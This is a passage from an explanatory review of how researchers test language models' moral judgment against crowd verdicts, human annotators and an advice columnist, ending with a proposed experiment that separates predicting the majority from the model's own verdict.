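The size of the gap between a model's acceptance rate and people's doesn't show whether the model agrees with the majority. If 45% of people accept an act, a model that accepts it 79% of the time and one that accepts it 11% of the time both have a gap of 0.34, but only the second usually agrees with the majority.

The models also read different texts from the Reddit users, who had judged the original posts. To make it harder for models to rely on remembered posts, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the dilemmas and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as resembling posts from the forum. In a separate check, readers of the two versions mostly gave the same answers to questions about the story (86–92% agreement), but details lost in the rewriting could explain part of the gap.

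Russo and colleagues also sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models may really draw on a narrower range of values when they discuss moral problems. But this comparison sets a large crowd against repeated answers from a few models, and a single wise person who answered every dilemma 32 times would probably also favour certain values.

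The team then tried to bring the models closer to the crowd by adding a few values to each prompt, drawn at random according to how often people mention them when discussing that topic. The gap, which was 22 percentage points for the mixture of models, fell to 8. It fell from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas and from 24 to 11 on 300 new ones. The models probably became better at simulating the crowd, rather than better judges, because the prompt contained information about the crowd.

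### Finding the facts that matter

Most moral datasets use short scenarios in which nearly every detail is relevant. A model could often predict the common verdict from a loaded word such as "betrayed". A good judge should also reach a sound verdict when the wording is neutral and the important facts are mixed with unimportant ones.

Kilov and colleagues tested this in two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The first used 12 published scenarios. The models and 22 laypeople listed the morally relevant features of a scenario, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five points.

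The second experiment used 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, which GPT-4o had rewritten to remove morally loaded language. It had new participants and 586 new raters, and added answers from professional philosophers.

The researchers estimated a score, β, for each model relative to the laypeople. The probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to a layperson's is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so a β of 0.33 means a 58% chance. The table gives these probabilities for the question of who better identified the relevant features.

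| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of the five points. On the new scenarios, three were worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those were also worse at weighting them. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. One would expect this pattern if the models had relied partly on how published scenarios highlight what matters.

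Memorization could also explain this result, since the published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, while the new ones were not. The second experiment removed both the familiar text and the helpful wording, so it can't show which one the models had relied on. Testing models on two versions of the same new scenario, one with loaded wording and one without, would separate the two explanations.

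The absolute comparison also favoured people, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. But they did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second.

A more basic problem is that laypeople decided which analysis was better. On average, 72–73% of raters chose the more popular answer in a pair. With about eight to twelve raters per pair, random choices would produce 61–64%, so the raters agreed only moderately. They also did not rate the philosophers' analyses above those by laypeople on any point. Philosophers may be no better at analysing everyday dilemmas, or the raters may not have recognised the better analyses.

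These models are also old. The newer ones Zhu and Lazar tested covered most of the points on philosophers' checklists, so current models may not share the weakness. The design is still useful because removing loaded wording should lower the score of a model that relies on it but have little effect on a good judge's.

### Advice that people prefer

Other researchers have asked people whether they prefer a model's moral advice to a person's. A model with good judgment would sometimes give unwelcome advice, while a model that predicts people's preferences would write what they like to read. When good advice is also appealing, both models would do well in this comparison.

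*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early example of such a test, run with 286 US adults. The participants read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one explanation in each pair and a university student the other, but the participants didn't know a computer was involved. They agreed with GPT-4 on about two more pairs than with the students, and found it more intelligent on about three more. They also rated it as more virtuous, fair and trustworthy, though not more compassionate.

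The researchers had picked highly rated explanations from 68 students, so the human explanations weren't unusually weak for undergraduates. But GPT-4's were about 25% longer on average, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. When Aharoni and colleagues later told participants that a computer had written one text in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time. Many said they had recognized it by its word choice and length.

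Danica Dillion and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its lead.

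Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data might have included some of those columns. They used 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its style. In a pilot study, raters found the two sources' advice about equally useful. When they had to choose without knowing who had written which, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for people recruited online, 51.3% for business students and 55.5% for a small panel of academics and clergy. Only 11 experts made these choices, so the panel's result is compatible with a clear preference for either source.

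In the main experiment, 642 people recruited online preferred GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when the researchers hid its source, and 46.8% of the time when they revealed it. The advice was the same in both cases, so its quality can't explain why the preference reversed.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found a similar bias with answers from older GPT-3.5 models. Their participants agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written. That result could also mean that people attribute answers they dislike to machines. Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the source, so in their experiment the label itself must have affected the choices.

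These studies measure a majority opinion about which advice is better, so they have the same problem as majority labels. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowdworkers' casual ratings are more reliable than Appiah's judgment. Adding raters wouldn't remove a shared preference for longer, warmer or more confident writing. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged substance and delivery together.

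Preference training should also help chat models on this kind of test, so a high rating may show mainly that the training worked. The advice may still be good, and the ratings do show that many people find it useful, but they don't show whether it is better or only more attractive.

An editor could rewrite the columnist's advice in GPT-4o's style, and vice versa, without changing what either recommends. If raters then preferred the columnist's recommendations, GPT-4o's lead came mostly from its writing. Kilov and colleagues suggest a similar step for their own comparison. Even with style held constant, the result would be a majority opinion about the substance, and someone would still have to check whether it was right.

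### The same task for people and models

In the norms study, the participants gave their own ratings while the models estimated the average. To compare them fairly, researchers would ask both to predict the majority answer and pay the people for accuracy, so that they have a reason to try. None of the studies above did this. Garcia and colleagues paid participants five cents for each correct guess, but the participants were guessing whether a person or a machine had written an answer.

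Such an experiment would be fairly simple:

1. One group of people gives its own verdict on each item, and these verdicts determine the majority answers.
2. A second group predicts the majority answer to each item and receives a small payment for every correct prediction.
3. The model gets the second group's instructions, word for word.
4. In a separate session, the model and the second group also give their own verdicts.

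Since nobody in the second group helps to make the labels, there is no need to leave anyone's vote out.

The researchers could also ask what share of the first group said yes. In that case, they might pay 1 − (r − x)² dollars, where r is the reported share and x is the actual one. The expected penalty is then

E[(r − x)²] = (r − E[x])² + Var(x).

The second term doesn't depend on the answer, so people earn the most on average by reporting their honest best estimate. Their estimates would show whether they know that a question is close, which a yes-or-no answer would not.

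Suppose the annotators in the 100-item example were also asked to predict the majority label. If they scored at least 88%, as the model did, the model's lead would have come entirely from the difference between the tasks. If they scored only 83%, the model would be better than the average person at predicting the majority. With 100 items, the model's score has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real study would need many more items to detect small differences.

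The model's own verdicts from step 4 would help separate prediction from judgment. An American who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 could still have correctly predicted that most people would disagree. A model that can only predict the majority would give the same answer whether asked for its own verdict or the majority's. The most informative items are therefore those where a model's own verdict differs from its prediction.

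A difference between a model's verdict and its prediction of the majority vote wouldn't by itself show good judgment. It might come from the different wording of the two questions, or from views the developer had trained into the model. Reviewers would have to assess the model's reasons for departing from the majority without knowing the votes or whether the reasons came from a person or a model. They should assess the reasons of people who knowingly depart from the majority in the same way. If the model's departures stood up to review more often than people's, that would be evidence of better judgment, which majority labels can't provide. These items might be rare. If a model's verdict differed from its prediction on 5% of items, researchers would need 1,000 items to get about 50 for review.
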